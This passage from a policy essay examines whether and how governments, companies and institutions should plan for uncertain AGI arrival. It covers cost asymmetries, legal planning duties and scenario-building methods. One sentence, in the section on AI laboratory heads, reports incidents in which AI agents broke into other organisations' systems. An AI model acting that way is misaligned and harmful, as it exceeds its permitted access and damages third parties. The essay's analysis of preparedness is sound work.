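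This seems to suggest that deep uncertainty could bring back the case for waiting. But the worst case for Delaney's investor is a small payoff, while for a cautious government trying to protect the public, it is that AGI comes early and does great harm. That possibility makes preparation more valuable, as long as it is ready in time.

### Benefits and taxes as slow preparations

Sarma and colleagues think governments can mostly decide when to help displaced workers by watching jobs and wages rather than forecasts. But they say governments must prepare that help in advance. Room in the budget for higher unemployment insurance, places on retraining courses, and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs all take years of legislation and administration.

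*Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) reports on an IMF workshop in December 2025 whose participants worked through two scenarios, a slow and a fast spread of powerful AI. In both, workers lose jobs, so governments collect less tax on wages while more people need help. Insurance that depends on past employment works less well as jobs become scarce. Participants wanted payments that could expand quickly without depending on employment, and higher taxes on capital and unusually high profits.

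Neither reform is quick. Payroll records show who has lost a job and what they earned, so a system that no longer relies on employment needs another way to find people and check their incomes. Capital is difficult to tax because companies can move it abroad, which is one reason the IMF participants wanted countries to cooperate on taxation. The paper also treats governments' ability to adapt such systems as a limit on how well they can manage the change, so money alone would not be enough.

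The lead time depends on what the government is trying to build. Sending every adult the same payment would take a much simpler system than paying only those who had lost work to AI, but it would probably cost more and pay many people who did not need it. A government could accept that risk and build nothing in advance, or it could do the slow work early, such as passing the necessary legislation and linking the records, and set the size of the payment once it saw what was happening. If the early work cut the remaining lead time from five years to one, a year's warning would be enough, and the government would recover much of the value of waiting.

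### Harms large enough to justify anything

In the table of break-even chances, multiplying the harm by ten divided the break-even chance by ten. Someone who wants a programme can therefore keep raising the assumed harm until the programme seems justified. A programme that costs 2 units and would avoid a billion units of harm breaks even at a chance of two in a billion, which nobody can tell from zero. Sarma and colleagues also object that an appeal to unequal costs can justify almost any level of precautionary spending.

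Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. In the thought experiment, an unarmed stranger asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with an enormous reward. Pascal does not believe him, but however small a chance he gives the promise, the stranger can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet looks like a good bet.

Planning for AGI differs from Pascal's mugging, in which enormous stakes make up for a tiny probability, because the chance that AGI will arrive isn't tiny. If that chance is 20 percent, a preparation that costs 2 units would need to prevent only 10 units of harm from AGI to break even, so it can be justified without assuming a catastrophe. Even a 1 percent chance of disaster isn't too small to plan for, since people insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that.

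The problem can still arise from the other probabilities. Suppose AGI has a 20 percent chance of arriving, a 1 percent chance of destroying civilisation if it does, and an agency's new programme has one chance in ten thousand of preventing this. The programme then has two chances in ten million of saving civilisation. At a cost of 2, it is worthwhile only if the end of civilisation counts as a loss of at least 10 million. The figure of one in ten thousand is also a guess, so quoting only the 20 percent would make the programme look much better supported than it is.

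Appeals to unlimited harm can also support the opposite policy. An opponent of the programme can say that it might delay a cure for most diseases, or let a hostile state develop AGI first, and can claim that those losses are as large as the argument requires. Once both sides do this, comparing the costs no longer helps anyone decide.

A finance ministry can first test a proposal against harms it has some experience of estimating, such as a deep recession or a serious cyberattack. If reducing those harms would justify the proposal's cost, the ministry can approve it without an argument about extinction. Some people will object that this ignores the worst outcomes, which may matter most. The ministry can still consider a proposal whose cost is justified only by the worst outcomes, but it should ask for good evidence that the proposal would make them less likely.

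### Rules that are hard to withdraw

According to the argument, preparing too early is a tolerable mistake because a government can stop paying if AGI does not arrive. That is reasonable for a software contract, but a law may outlast the reason for it. Sims writes in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that sunk costs and political inflexibility make environmental policy hard to undo, and that this often affects the best policy more than the permanence of the damage does. That comparison may not hold for AI, but legislatures are no more flexible about AI policy.

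There is a further reason to expect rules on AI to last. Participants in the IMF workshop warned that badly designed regulation could favour the dominant firms, because they can absorb the cost of complying. Those firms would then have a reason to defend the rule, and the start-ups that might have opposed it would not exist.

Regulating late can be just as difficult, because once millions of people and most large companies depend on an AI product, they will oppose a government that wants to restrict it. Both regulating and waiting can therefore have effects that are hard to reverse, as in Pindyck's example, so irreversibility doesn't show in general whether a government should regulate early. A government can reduce the harm from being wrong by giving a rule an expiry date, or by requiring firms to report information before it limits what they may sell. In Pindyck's terms, the more of a policy's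 cost the government can recover by reversing it, the less it gains by waiting.

### If AGI comes before the preparation is ready

Sarma and colleagues accept that many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready if AGI arrives on the earliest forecast dates. They conclude that governments should begin at once and prioritize the measures that can be put in place quickly.

A five-year project won't be finished in time if AGI arrives in two years, even if it begins at once. The possibility of an early arrival is a reason to choose projects that would be useful within months, such as a list of officials to call in an emergency, an agreement with AI companies to share test results, or a draft law that parliament could pass in a week.

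Slower projects can also be worthwhile despite the short dates. In the Forethought essay, Ord estimates that a book that takes about five years to have an effect keeps about 80 percent of its value after allowing for the chance that transformative AI comes first. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after the same allowance. A public body could apply the same discount to a benefit system. The system might look less attractive than an equally useful quick measure, but a large enough advantage in a late arrival would make up for a 20 percent risk that AI arrives before the system is ready.

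### Which preparations the argument supports

Sarma and colleagues separate measures that are worth having in many scenarios from measures that make sense only for certain arrival dates. The first group includes technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, ways of tracking what AI can do, and forums for countries to coordinate. The second includes strict near-term safety requirements, which make sense if AGI arrives early, and waiting to see what happens to workers, which makes sense if it arrives late.

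Those who reject the charge that preparing for AGI is a gamble usually point to testing staff and monitoring. A team that can test a system for dangerous knowledge of biology is useful now and will probably still be useful in 2040, though its skills may go out of date as the technology changes. Sarma and colleagues answer that a government should invest in an institution that can test whatever systems appear, without betting on one technical design. The government would then have to keep paying to retrain or replace staff until AGI arrives.

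If the team is worth having without AGI, though, the argument from unequal costs does little to support it, because a government could hire it to deal with today's AI. The argument matters more for preparations that would be mostly wasted if AGI never came, but are cheap and take a long time:

| Preparation | Use without AGI | Can the government undo it? | Support from unequal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
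| Written contingency plan | Some, in other emergencies | Yes | Strong, because it costs only staff time |
| Testing staff and monitoring | Considerable | Mostly | Strong, but much of the case does not need AGI |
| Legal authority, records and software for emergency benefits | Some, in an ordinary recession | Partly | Good, because the lead time is long |
| Large benefit system, fully staffed and funded | Limited | With difficulty | Only if both the chance of AGI and the harm avoided are high |
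| Binding limits on AI, or a tax on automation | Disputed, and may be negative | Often with difficulty | Weak |

The argument from unequal costs gives little support to limits on AI or taxes on automation, because their cost is not small and extends beyond the government's budget, and governments have over-prepared for threats that did not arrive. Some limits may still be justified. If testers found that an AI system available today could help someone make a pathogen, a government might restrict it at once because of that result, regardless of the chance that AGI will arrive. Without such evidence, the government can draft the restriction and decide who would enforce it, but delay the vote. This shortens the lead time without imposing costs on firms or their customers in the meantime.

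## What a duty to plan demands, and of whom

If a contingency plan takes a few months of staff time and might prevent great harm, a sensible leader will write one. Writing it is good advice but not yet a duty, because people often ignore good advice without wronging anybody. Someone who saves nothing for retirement, for example, may be foolish, but other people have little reason to complain.

### Good advice and duty

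If planning is a duty and not just advice, leaders owe it to someone who could fairly complain if they neglected it, and they deserve blame for neglecting it even if no harm follows. A ferry captain who sails without checking the lifeboats wrongs the passengers even if the crossing is calm. By the same reasoning, a captain who checked everything carefully is not to blame if a freak wave sinks the ship.

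Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, but people can already judge whether a minister is meeting a duty to plan. They can look at what she has asked her officials and what she has done with the answers. If leaders deserved blame only when AGI arrived before they were ready, nobody could say today whether she was failing.

Few of those who call for planning claim that it is a duty. Mitre calls it "prudent". RAND's introduction to his interview goes further, saying that the US government "needs to take steps now", but that could mean only that the government will regret it otherwise. Korinek and Bo Li offer policy advice. Ord comes closest to claiming a duty. In the Forethought essay he calls it "irresponsible" for a minister to believe whichever credible date is most convenient, and he has since said that ministers are obligated to pay attention to all the dates that experts find credible. But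 the reason he gives in the essay is that rationality requires this, and because a person can be irrational without wronging anyone, a duty to plan needs a further justification.

### Where the duty could come from

One possible basis for a duty to plan is holding public office. Residents can't each build a benefit system or test an AI model for dangerous knowledge of biology. They pay taxes so that a government can do such things, and if it doesn't, they go without. People who accept office know this, so they owe residents reasonable care. Company directors owe a similar duty to a narrower group. This explains who could complain and why, but it doesn't settle which threats deserve a plan, and a ministry can't plan for every conceivable disaster. The duty therefore covers AGI only if the chance of it is serious and a plan would help.

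The philosopher Hans Jonas traced responsibility to power. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that older ethics could concentrate on neighbours and the near future because people could do little damage beyond them. Modern technology can change the conditions of life for people not yet born, who cannot object. Jonas compared this to a parent's responsibility for an infant. That responsibility comes from the parent's power and the infant's helplessness, and needs no agreement between them. He concluded that people have a duty to imagine the distant effects of their technology and to let themselves be moved by them. When forecasts conflict and the survival of humanity is at stake, he would give the bad forecast priority.

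Jonas clearly claims a duty to picture distant effects, which is close to what scenario planners do. His argument applies most strongly to the heads of AI laboratories, who have the most power over the technology. His preference for the bad forecast is less useful, because there is usually more than one bad forecast. AI might escape human control, or a hostile state might build AGI first while others hold back, and his rule can't be used to decide which to fear more. Jonas also rested his ethics on the claim that humanity ought to go on existing, which he defended with a metaphysics that many philosophers reject. But a leader can accept the duty to picture distant effects without accepting the rest of his theory, because nobody can weigh effects they have never considered.

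Stephen Gardiner's ground is precaution. The precautionary principle recommends guarding against a serious threat without waiting for proof, and critics object that it forbids everything, because every option threatens something. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Gardiner restricts it. He would have people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin, but only when four conditions hold. He takes the first three from John Rawls. They give different results for planning and for acting:

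| Condition | Writing a contingency plan | Halting AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has reliable probabilities | Mostly holds, though a planner may trust a rough range | The same |
| People care little about gains above the minimum they can secure | Holds, because they give up only some staff time | Doubtful, because they might give up new medicines and economic growth |
| The other options could end in something unacceptable | Holds if millions could lose their income with no help ready | Holds in some scenarios, but a halt could also end badly if a hostile state carried on |
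| The feared outcomes are realistic | Holds for cyberattacks, and probably for mass job losses | Disputed for human extinction |

So Gardiner's principle supports planning much better than it supports a halt. But the principle uses maximin, which compares only the worst outcomes. If the worst outcome is extinction, and a plan for paying benefits would do nothing to prevent it, then under that rule, having the plan is no better than having none. The principle therefore helps only with harms that the plan could reduce. It is also a rule for choosing well, so it creates a duty only for someone who already owes other people care.

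Ord describes a mayor who ignores a 20 percent chance that a volcano will erupt next year. The mayor owes his town more care than that. Most people would blame him even if the volcano did not erupt, and he would still have wronged the residents. The example is persuasive because he holds an office, the residents rely on him, and he could do something useful.

Planning for AGI is less urgent than planning for the volcano. Ord's 20 percent chance of transformative AI covers five years, or a little over 4 percent a year if spread evenly. Volcanologists also have past eruptions to study, and a mayor knows roughly what lava does to a town. But leaders still have a duty to plan for AGI, since a mayor with no evacuation plan would be at fault even if the chance of an eruption were 4 percent a year.

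The example also shows how far the duty extends. Ord has since added that the mayor should have an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes within a year, and should start building earthworks to divert the lava in case it takes ten. The evacuation plan is planning, the earthworks are preparing, and neither is a reason to order everyone out of town today, which would be acting.

### Planning duties already in law

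The UK's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* requires local councils, police chiefs, fire authorities and hospital trusts with emergency departments to assess the risk of an emergency "from time to time". They must keep plans for preventing it, limiting its effects and continuing their own work, and consider after an assessment whether to change those plans. They do not have to wait for a particular probability or an agreed date before planning.

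An emergency, for this purpose, is an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. Damage to welfare includes deaths, homelessness and the loss of money, food, water or power supplies. An AI-assisted attack on a water company would easily qualify. Mass unemployment is not listed, though it might count if it threatened to make many people homeless, and ministers can add events by order. So a council may have to plan for some effects of AGI, but it has no duty to plan for AGI as such. The government's list of national risks also focuses on specific effects. IBTimes UK's *UK Warns AI Could Target Water Supplies and Police Systems* reports that the new entries ministers linked to AI in 2026 were cyberattacks on water, police communications and data infrastructure.

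If a listed body neglects its duty, a minister or another listed body can take it to the High Court. The section on enforcement gives residents no such right, although the plans protect them.

The Act is still in force, and the government is reviewing it. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026), a consultation that closed on 4 October, describes two relevant gaps. Central government has no statutory duty to plan like the one councils have. Its arrangements depend on ministers answering to Parliament for their departments, and the Cabinet Office asked whether to bring those arrangements under the Act. The second gap is that no law or guidance defines what the mayors of England's regional "strategic authorities" must do about emergencies. If Ord's mayor held one of those posts, he would have no legal duty to plan for the volcano, although the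 local council would.

Company directors have a different kind of duty. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where a 1996 judgment involving the health company Caremark set the standard. Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* explains that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a reasonable system for monitoring risks and reporting them to the board. They can also be liable if they have such a system and deliberately ignore its reports.

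A recent case shows how little this demands. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing airliner in flight, and shareholders sued the directors and officers for ignoring dozens of warnings. Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case on 13 August 2026 because the board had strong reporting systems and had used its judgement about the risks. According to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), a warning counts only if it clearly signals illegality or imminent damage to the company, the directors consciously ignore it, and it relates closely to the harm that follows. A forecast that AGI may arrive by 2030 would almost certainly fail this test. Such claims also rarely reach trial. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) reports that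 the first to do so, against directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, finished in March 2026 after more than a decade of litigation.

Delaware law therefore requires a board to monitor risks but lets it decide whether to plan for them. The duty is to the company and its shareholders, so a worker who loses a job to the company's AI has no claim under it. The duty could matter more as AI spreads. A March 2026 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog argues that AI can become a "mission-critical" risk, the kind a board must watch most closely.

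The United States also has a law that mentions AGI by name. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act, requires the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must write a policy for AI systems that "approach or achieve" AGI, analyse where the technology is heading "across multiple time horizons", and study what adversaries might do with AGI. Congress thus required planning without choosing an arrival date, much as Ord recommends.

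The procedural demands are light. The committee must meet every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, with the unclassified part of the report open to the public. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, note that it could meet only three or four times before the report is due, and that Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own. They worry that its senior members will hand the work to subordinates and treat it as a formality. On 30 June they could find no public sign that the committee existed, although the department did not have to announce it. Senator Jim Banks had asked for a briefing in March.

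The committee closes on 31 December 2027. Kokotajlo forecasts a 72 percent chance that AI as good as top human experts will arrive after January 2029, more than a year after the committee closes. Its remit is defence, so its members do not have to consider what AGI would do to jobs or schools.

None of these laws contains a general duty to plan for AGI, but they show that legislators can require planning for events whose timing nobody can predict. Such laws can't guarantee good plans, as the failures of legally required pandemic planning showed.

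### Five leaders

A reasonable version of the duty requires any leader to find out how AGI, arriving early or late, could affect the people who depend on the institution, decide who would respond and how, and look again when the evidence changes. A leader who does this in good faith may conclude that a separate AGI plan isn't worth writing, and does not breach the duty by being wrong about the date. Breaches include refusing to ask how AGI could affect those people, suppressing a warning, and choosing a date because it suits the budget.

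**A head of government** has the widest duty, because no one else can make every department take part. President Trump made a start in October 2026 with a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the group has 120 days to report on AI risks, including risks to the energy, transport and financial systems, and on the dangers of regulating too much. Democrats in Congress object that a task force can't replace enforceable safeguards, but a government could fulfil its duty to plan without adopting such safeguards. A more relevant worry is that the newspaper doesn't list job losses among the group's topics. If no other part of government is working on them either, the president has left a gap that only he can fill. A head of government would clearly breach the duty by putting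 nobody in charge of planning, or by telling departments to assume that AGI will arrive after the next election.

**The head of an AI laboratory** has the strictest duty. The company creates the risk, and its staff will probably know about a dangerous capability before anyone else. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* describes incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, so the heads of those companies can't treat harm from autonomous AI as a remote possibility. They can decide in advance which test result would halt a training run, who has the authority to halt it, and whom to call in government. Failing to make such a plan would breach their duty even if every model behaved well.

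Some leaders have also made promises. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed in September to internal evaluations, outside audits and reviews by their boards. The agreement is voluntary, but a promise can create a moral duty where the law creates none. A chief executive who signed it and then kept bad results from the auditors would be breaking a promise to the public as well as planning badly.

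**The finance minister of a small, poor state** may have a handful of economists, a debt crisis and no influence over AI companies. She can't be expected to build an emergency payment system for a threat that may be decades away. She could ask one economist to spend a few weeks estimating what the budget would lose if foreign firms replaced the country's call centres with AI. She could also find out which services depend on foreign AI. The consulting firm BCG recounts that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its most advanced models, and later reversed the order. A customs office that relied on such a model would need another way to work. The minister could justifiably spend most of her budget on malaria, but she would be at fault if she borrowed for twenty years against call-centre taxes without asking whether they would last.

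**A hospital manager** in England already works under a legal duty to plan if the hospital has an emergency department, though the duty falls on the trust that runs it. The useful scenarios are close to present problems. Hackers might use AI to shut down patient records, or the hospital might lose a diagnostic system that its doctors depend on. Staff can practise working without the records or the system. Letting doctors depend on an AI system with no plan for what to do if it fails would be a breach. How many doctors the country should train if AI can do much of their work is a question for the health ministry.

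**A school head** has the weakest duty of the five. The Civil Contingencies Act doesn't list schools, and a head usually can't change the national curriculum or the exams. The subject still matters to pupils, because a child who turned five in 2026 will turn 18 in 2039, a year after Ord's median date for transformative AI. The education ministry has most of the duty because it has the staff and authority to consider what that child should learn. The head could reasonably discuss the question with teachers once a year and avoid a ten-year contract for a single AI tutor. A head who did neither would be ignoring good advice, but probably wouldn't be wronging anyone.

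### Mandate, shared responsibility and means

One objection to the duty is that leaders have no mandate to plan for remote possibilities. On this view, voters choose governments to deal with housing, hospitals and prices, and an official who spends public money on AGI is following her own interests. Politicians feel this pressure. The Straits Times' *UK makes quiet shift to prepare for supply chain shortages* (2026) reports that Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, delayed a campaign urging households to prepare for emergencies because it might have seemed too pessimistic a start to his time in office. The government published the advice quietly in October.

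But a 20 to 50 percent chance that AGI arrives by around the end of 2030 is not remote, and voters expect governments to handle emergencies that no party mentioned in its campaign. Parliament did not limit councils to assessing risks that voters had chosen. The objection is much stronger against acting than against planning, and the public should have a say before a government taxes automation. Planning leaves that choice open, provided the government does not use the plan to give itself emergency powers in secret. Publishing most of the plan would help, as both the British and the American laws require in some form.

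A second objection is that if ministers, mayors, companies and international bodies all share a duty to plan for AGI, nobody in particular owes it, and each can wait for the others. This happens in planning for ordinary emergencies. In England and Wales, councils, police forces and hospitals plan together in Local Resilience Forums, which cannot direct their members, and the Cabinet Office says some members take part much more than others.

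The usual remedy is to name someone responsible. British ministers already give each major risk to a lead department, and Delaware courts divide responsibility by job. Mondaq's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case* describes how a judge allowed claims to proceed against a drug company's chief executive and chief scientific officer because their work included complying with drug regulations, but dismissed the claims against the finance chief because his did not.

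Responsibility for AGI planning is harder to assign, since AGI could affect jobs, defence and public health at once. IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Warns UK Is Underprepared for Cyber Attacks* reports that a House of Lords committee found a similar problem in British emergency planning in general, which it called fragmented, and asked for a cabinet minister responsible only for resilience. Until somebody has the job, whoever could have assigned it is to blame for the lack of a plan, and in most countries that is the head of government. Much of the work falls to individual institutions anyway, such as a hospital's plan for running without its AI systems, which no other institution will write.

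The last objection is that nobody can have a duty to do what they cannot do. BCG supplies the factual premise, writing that company leaders "cannot really prepare" for AGI, which it defines as AI with expert-level skill at everything the human mind can do. Its reason is that knowledge work would lose its value and even firms in other trades would lose their customers. It advises chief executives to plan for AI that stays very good at some tasks and poor at others. If nothing a company does will help once AGI arrives, it may as well choose whatever pays best if AGI doesn't arrive.

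That conclusion follows only if planning would make no difference. A company that can't save its business might still protect its pension fund, give its staff early warning, or arrange for another supplier to serve the hospitals that buy from it. Most forecasters also define a less complete AGI than BCG does, and it would probably leave companies more to do. The objection does limit how much any leader owes. The British Act includes such a limit, requiring a body to plan for keeping its own services running only "so far as is reasonably practicable".

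A lack of means doesn't always excuse leaders from planning. A minister who dismissed the only officials who understood AI can't claim that nobody was available to write the plan. A poor country's finance minister who never had such officials can say so, though she could still ask the IMF for help. Whether richer states owe her that help is part of a long-standing dispute about global justice. The AI companies have a more specific obligation to her, since they are creating the risk and could easily tell her what their systems can do.

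## What a scenario is and how a set of scenarios is built

Leaders who have to plan for AGI arriving early or late need to see where their plans would fail, and scenario planners try to describe each future in enough detail to show them. According to *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), a paper on generating scenarios by computer, the American strategists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener defined a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that draws attention to causes and decision points.

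### What a scenario is not

Suppose a labour ministry is worried about AI and jobs. It could ask for a forecast, such as the chance that unemployment will pass 10 percent by 2035, and anyone could later check whether it did. A scenario would instead describe how unemployment might get that high, including which employers replaced staff first, what happened to tax revenue and when the money for benefits ran out. The ministry can use the scenario without knowing how likely it is, because it wants to find out whether the benefit system would cope.

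*Scenarios* (Wack, 1985), an article on planning at the oil company Shell, argues that forecasts can be dangerous because they are so often right. Forecasters usually assume that tomorrow will resemble today, so their forecasts fail when conditions change most. In the summer of 1981, the median of five prominent forecasts for the American economy in 1982 was growth of 2.1 percent, but the economy shrank by 1.8 percent.

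Unlike a scenario, planners choose a *worst case* for its severity alone, for example a year in which every office worker loses their job. Studying it can show whether a ministry would survive that year, but a ministry that studied nothing else would learn little about milder futures, some of which need a different response.

The writer of a *story told to persuade* has already chosen a policy. A trade union might describe a town ruined by automation to win support for a tax on robots. The story could be accurate, but the union won't rewrite it to show the tax failing, whereas a scenario planner has to be willing to find that a favourite policy fails.

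In a *war game*, people play the decision-makers and choose how to respond to a scenario. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which the scenario is an AI crisis, and participants discuss it with a simulated National Security Advisor.

### From Kahn to Shell

At RAND in the 1950s, Kahn used scenarios to think about nuclear war, which had almost no past cases to learn from. His approach interested planners at Shell's French company, including the economist Pierre Wack. According to Harvard Business Review (2013), Shell's scenarios were never really about predicting the future.

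Wack's first attempt disappointed him. His team chose two uncertainties about the French energy market, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would open its oil market to foreign firms, and combined them into four scenarios. Each scenario pointed to an obvious strategy, but the strategies conflicted, and managers were no better able to choose. A later set for the whole company had the same problem.

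The team then studied why the oil producers behaved as they did. Saudi Arabia had vast reserves but already earned more than it could usefully spend. Indonesia could have spent far more but had limited reserves. No exporter had both large reserves and a large need for income, so none had a good reason to pump as much oil as the importing countries expected to buy. The team had seen a supply crisis as one of several possibilities but now thought it nearly certain.

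Shell's planners still didn't know when the disruption would come. In September 1972 they placed it in 1975, when a price agreement was due for renegotiation, but it came in October 1973. For the 1973 scenarios they also wrote two "phantom" versions, in which the crisis came 5 or 15 years later. They thought both were illusions, and used them to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too early. They chose the delays to match Shell's investment decisions, since a new oil facility took about 5 years to bring into service and about 15 to pay off.

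This is Wack's account of his own success. Oil was also easier to forecast than AGI, because he could work out the coming shortage from reserves and demand, while nobody knows what AGI requires. A planner can still choose dates as he did, by asking how long each important decision takes to carry out and to pay for itself.

### Building a set for a labour ministry

The usual method begins by choosing a decision and the period the scenarios will cover. The ministry has to decide how to change unemployment benefits and job training, and it plans to 2035. If a new benefit system takes five years to build, this period includes only a few years of its use, so a shorter one would be pointless. Shell made the mistake of choosing too short a period in an earlier planning system, which looked six years ahead although many oil projects took longer.

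Officials then list the forces that could change the number and kind of jobs, such as what AI can do, what it costs, how willing employers are to reorganise, licensing laws, union opposition, the age of the workforce and the state of the public finances. The list soon becomes too long to use. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, began its AGI scenarios with 25 forces and reduced them to nine. It kept a force only if it could change an important decision and was neither a remote cause nor a mere consequence of the others.

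The next step is to separate what is nearly certain from what is not. Wack's example is heavy rain in the upper Ganges basin. Anyone who knows the river can predict that the flood will reach the foothills within two days and Benares about a week after the rain, because the rain has already fallen. Similarly, the ministry knows that nearly everyone who will be of working age in 2035 has already been born. It also knows that employers will keep finding uses for today's AI even if no better system appears.

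The critical uncertainties are the forces that are both important and unpredictable. In a typical workshop, experts choose two and combine them in a grid. The ministry chooses the arrival date of AGI and the speed of diffusion, since AGI could come early and still spread slowly.

The ministry has to define the ends of each axis:

- **Arrival date.** "Early" means that AGI exists by 2030. "Late" means that it does not exist by the end of 2035, and perhaps never will.
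- **Diffusion.** "Fast" means that most employers who could profit from the available AI adopt it within three years. "Slow" means that this takes more than ten. The axis covers whatever AI exists, because a world without AGI can still automate many jobs.

| | Fast diffusion | Slow diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| **AGI by 2030** | Rapid replacement | Idle capability |
| **No AGI by 2035** | Steady automation | Long lull |

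The ministry can now write the four scenarios. The dates and figures in them are invented.

In the **rapid replacement** scenario, a company develops AGI in 2029. Banks, insurers and software firms replace most of their office staff within three years, and unemployment rises from 5 to 18 percent. Firms produce more than ever, but the government collects less tax on wages just as many more people claim benefits. Retraining an accountant as a programmer is useless because AI does that job too. Care homes and building sites still need people, but they can't hire everyone, and wages there fall as more people apply.

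**Idle capability.** AGI arrives in 2029 here as well, but most workplaces look familiar in 2035. Hospitals aren't allowed to use it without a licensed doctor, insurers won't cover its mistakes, and firms discover that their records are too disorganised for it to use. Unemployment is only 6 percent, but employers have stopped replacing people who leave, so school-leavers and graduates struggle to find a first job. Voters hear every day that AGI exists and can't understand why the ministry says the worst job losses are still to come.

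In the **steady automation** scenario, AI improves without becoming general, and employers adopt it quickly. Call centres close, bookkeeping shrinks, and a town that depended on one insurance company loses a fifth of its jobs. Other work remains because AI still fails at much of what nurses, electricians and managers do. Retraining therefore helps, and the ministry's main difficulty is that the new jobs are often in other towns and pay less at first.

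**Long lull.** A very expensive AI system disappoints its makers in 2028. Investors withdraw, work stops on half-built data centres, and many employers abandon their AI projects. The ministry faces an ordinary recession, followed by a shortage of workers as older people retire. The shortage is worst in accounting and translation, because students had avoided both subjects for years, believing AI would take the jobs.

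The names matter. Wack later called his 1972 scenarios clumsy because six was far too many and none had a name that conveyed what was driving events. In a sequel also called *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) recalls telling a futurist that the set was "impenetrable".

Finally, the ministry checks each scenario for contradictions. It would have to correct a draft of "Rapid replacement" in which revenue from wage taxes kept rising. Some contradictions appear only in the order of events. Abdelwahed and colleagues give the example of an oil embargo that continues after the countries imposing it have fallen out, even though it depends on their cooperation. Similarly, in "Idle capability", hospitals can't begin replacing doctors in 2031 if parliament doesn't change the licensing law until 2033.

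A grid like this leaves out some possibilities, such as AGI arriving in 2033, between the two ends of the axis. The "late" row also groups a world where AGI arrives in 2036 with one where it never does. The difference between them hardly matters for benefits up to 2035, but it would matter a great deal for a pension law meant to last until 2070.

The ministry could also get stuck where Wack did in France, with one scenario that requires emergency payments, another that requires more accountants, and no way to choose between them. To get further, officials would have to study what each group wants. An employer who expects to need fewer people will probably stop hiring before dismissing anyone, since this avoids redundancy pay and strikes. If so, young applicants lose out first in both scenarios where AGI comes early, and probably in "Steady automation" too. The ministry would then have found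 a problem that does not depend much on when AGI arrives.

### What published sets vary

In Korinek's first scenario, AGI does not arrive in the foreseeable future. It arrives in about 20 years in the second and in about five in the third. The first scenario assumes that people can learn tasks of unlimited complexity, so workers can keep moving to harder tasks as machines take over the easier ones. The other two assume a limit that machines will eventually reach. In the economic model behind the scenarios, which Korinek built with Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first in all three and collapse when the economy gets close to AGI.

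Wack might not have accepted this as scenario planning. According to Futurescreening (2015), which summarises a study of his private papers, he thought that changing a single variable was not enough, because in the real world other things always change with it. Korinek partly answers this objection by tracing the effects on output and wages. But his scenarios don't vary the speed of diffusion separately, so none of them is equivalent to "Idle capability". He mentions only as a caveat that regulation, chip shortages or a preference for human judges and priests could slow the use of AGI.

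Adding variables makes a set of scenarios richer but quickly makes it unmanageable. Convergence Analysis puts the limit for straightforward reasoning at about four to six variables. It describes one study with 14 variables and more than 15 million combinations. The researchers reduced these to four scenarios by surveying experts and using a computer to find clusters in the answers. Those scenarios can be no more accurate than the experts' own forecasts.

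CFG turned its nine forces into yes-or-no questions, including whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether at least 20 countries and regions sign a binding safety agreement. The nine questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. CFG removed the combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten stories, which it later revised with advice from 20 outside experts. CFG says the British government used the same technique, called morphological analysis, for its own AI scenarios for 2030.

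A set of eight scenarios from RAND is narrower. The scenarios differ in how far a few countries or companies control the development and ownership of AGI, and RAND uses them to examine which outcomes would be good or bad for the United States.

| Set | What varies | What it assumes or leaves out | Is there a case without AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek | Whether and when AGI arrives | Diffusion is not a separate choice | Yes, "business as usual" |
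| CFG | Nine yes-or-no questions about AI, safety and rivalry between states | Job losses and public uptake are treated as consequences | Yes, "Plateau" |
| RAND's eight scenarios | How centralised AGI is | AGI is developed | No |
| The ministry's grid | Arrival date and diffusion | Safety and international conflict | Yes, two |

None of these sets would suit every leader. CFG did not treat job losses as a separate force because it thought they depended largely on how autonomous AI becomes. That may be reasonable for a diplomat, but in the ministry's grid the same AGI leaves unemployment at 6 percent in one world and 18 percent in another. The ministry's grid would be just as unhelpful to a defence planner, because it does not cover war.

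### *AI 2027*, a single story

*AI 2027*, by contrast, follows one course of events in detail, in which a fictional company called OpenBrain is building the world's largest data centres by late 2025. Many readers have taken it as a forecast because its title includes a year and forecasters wrote it.

The AI 2027 scenario is partly a forecast. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors explain in a footnote that their median date for AGI was somewhat later than the scenario's, and that the scenario shows "something like our mode". The mode is the single most likely date, but AGI may still be much more likely to arrive at some other time, as in Kokotajlo's 2026 forecast.

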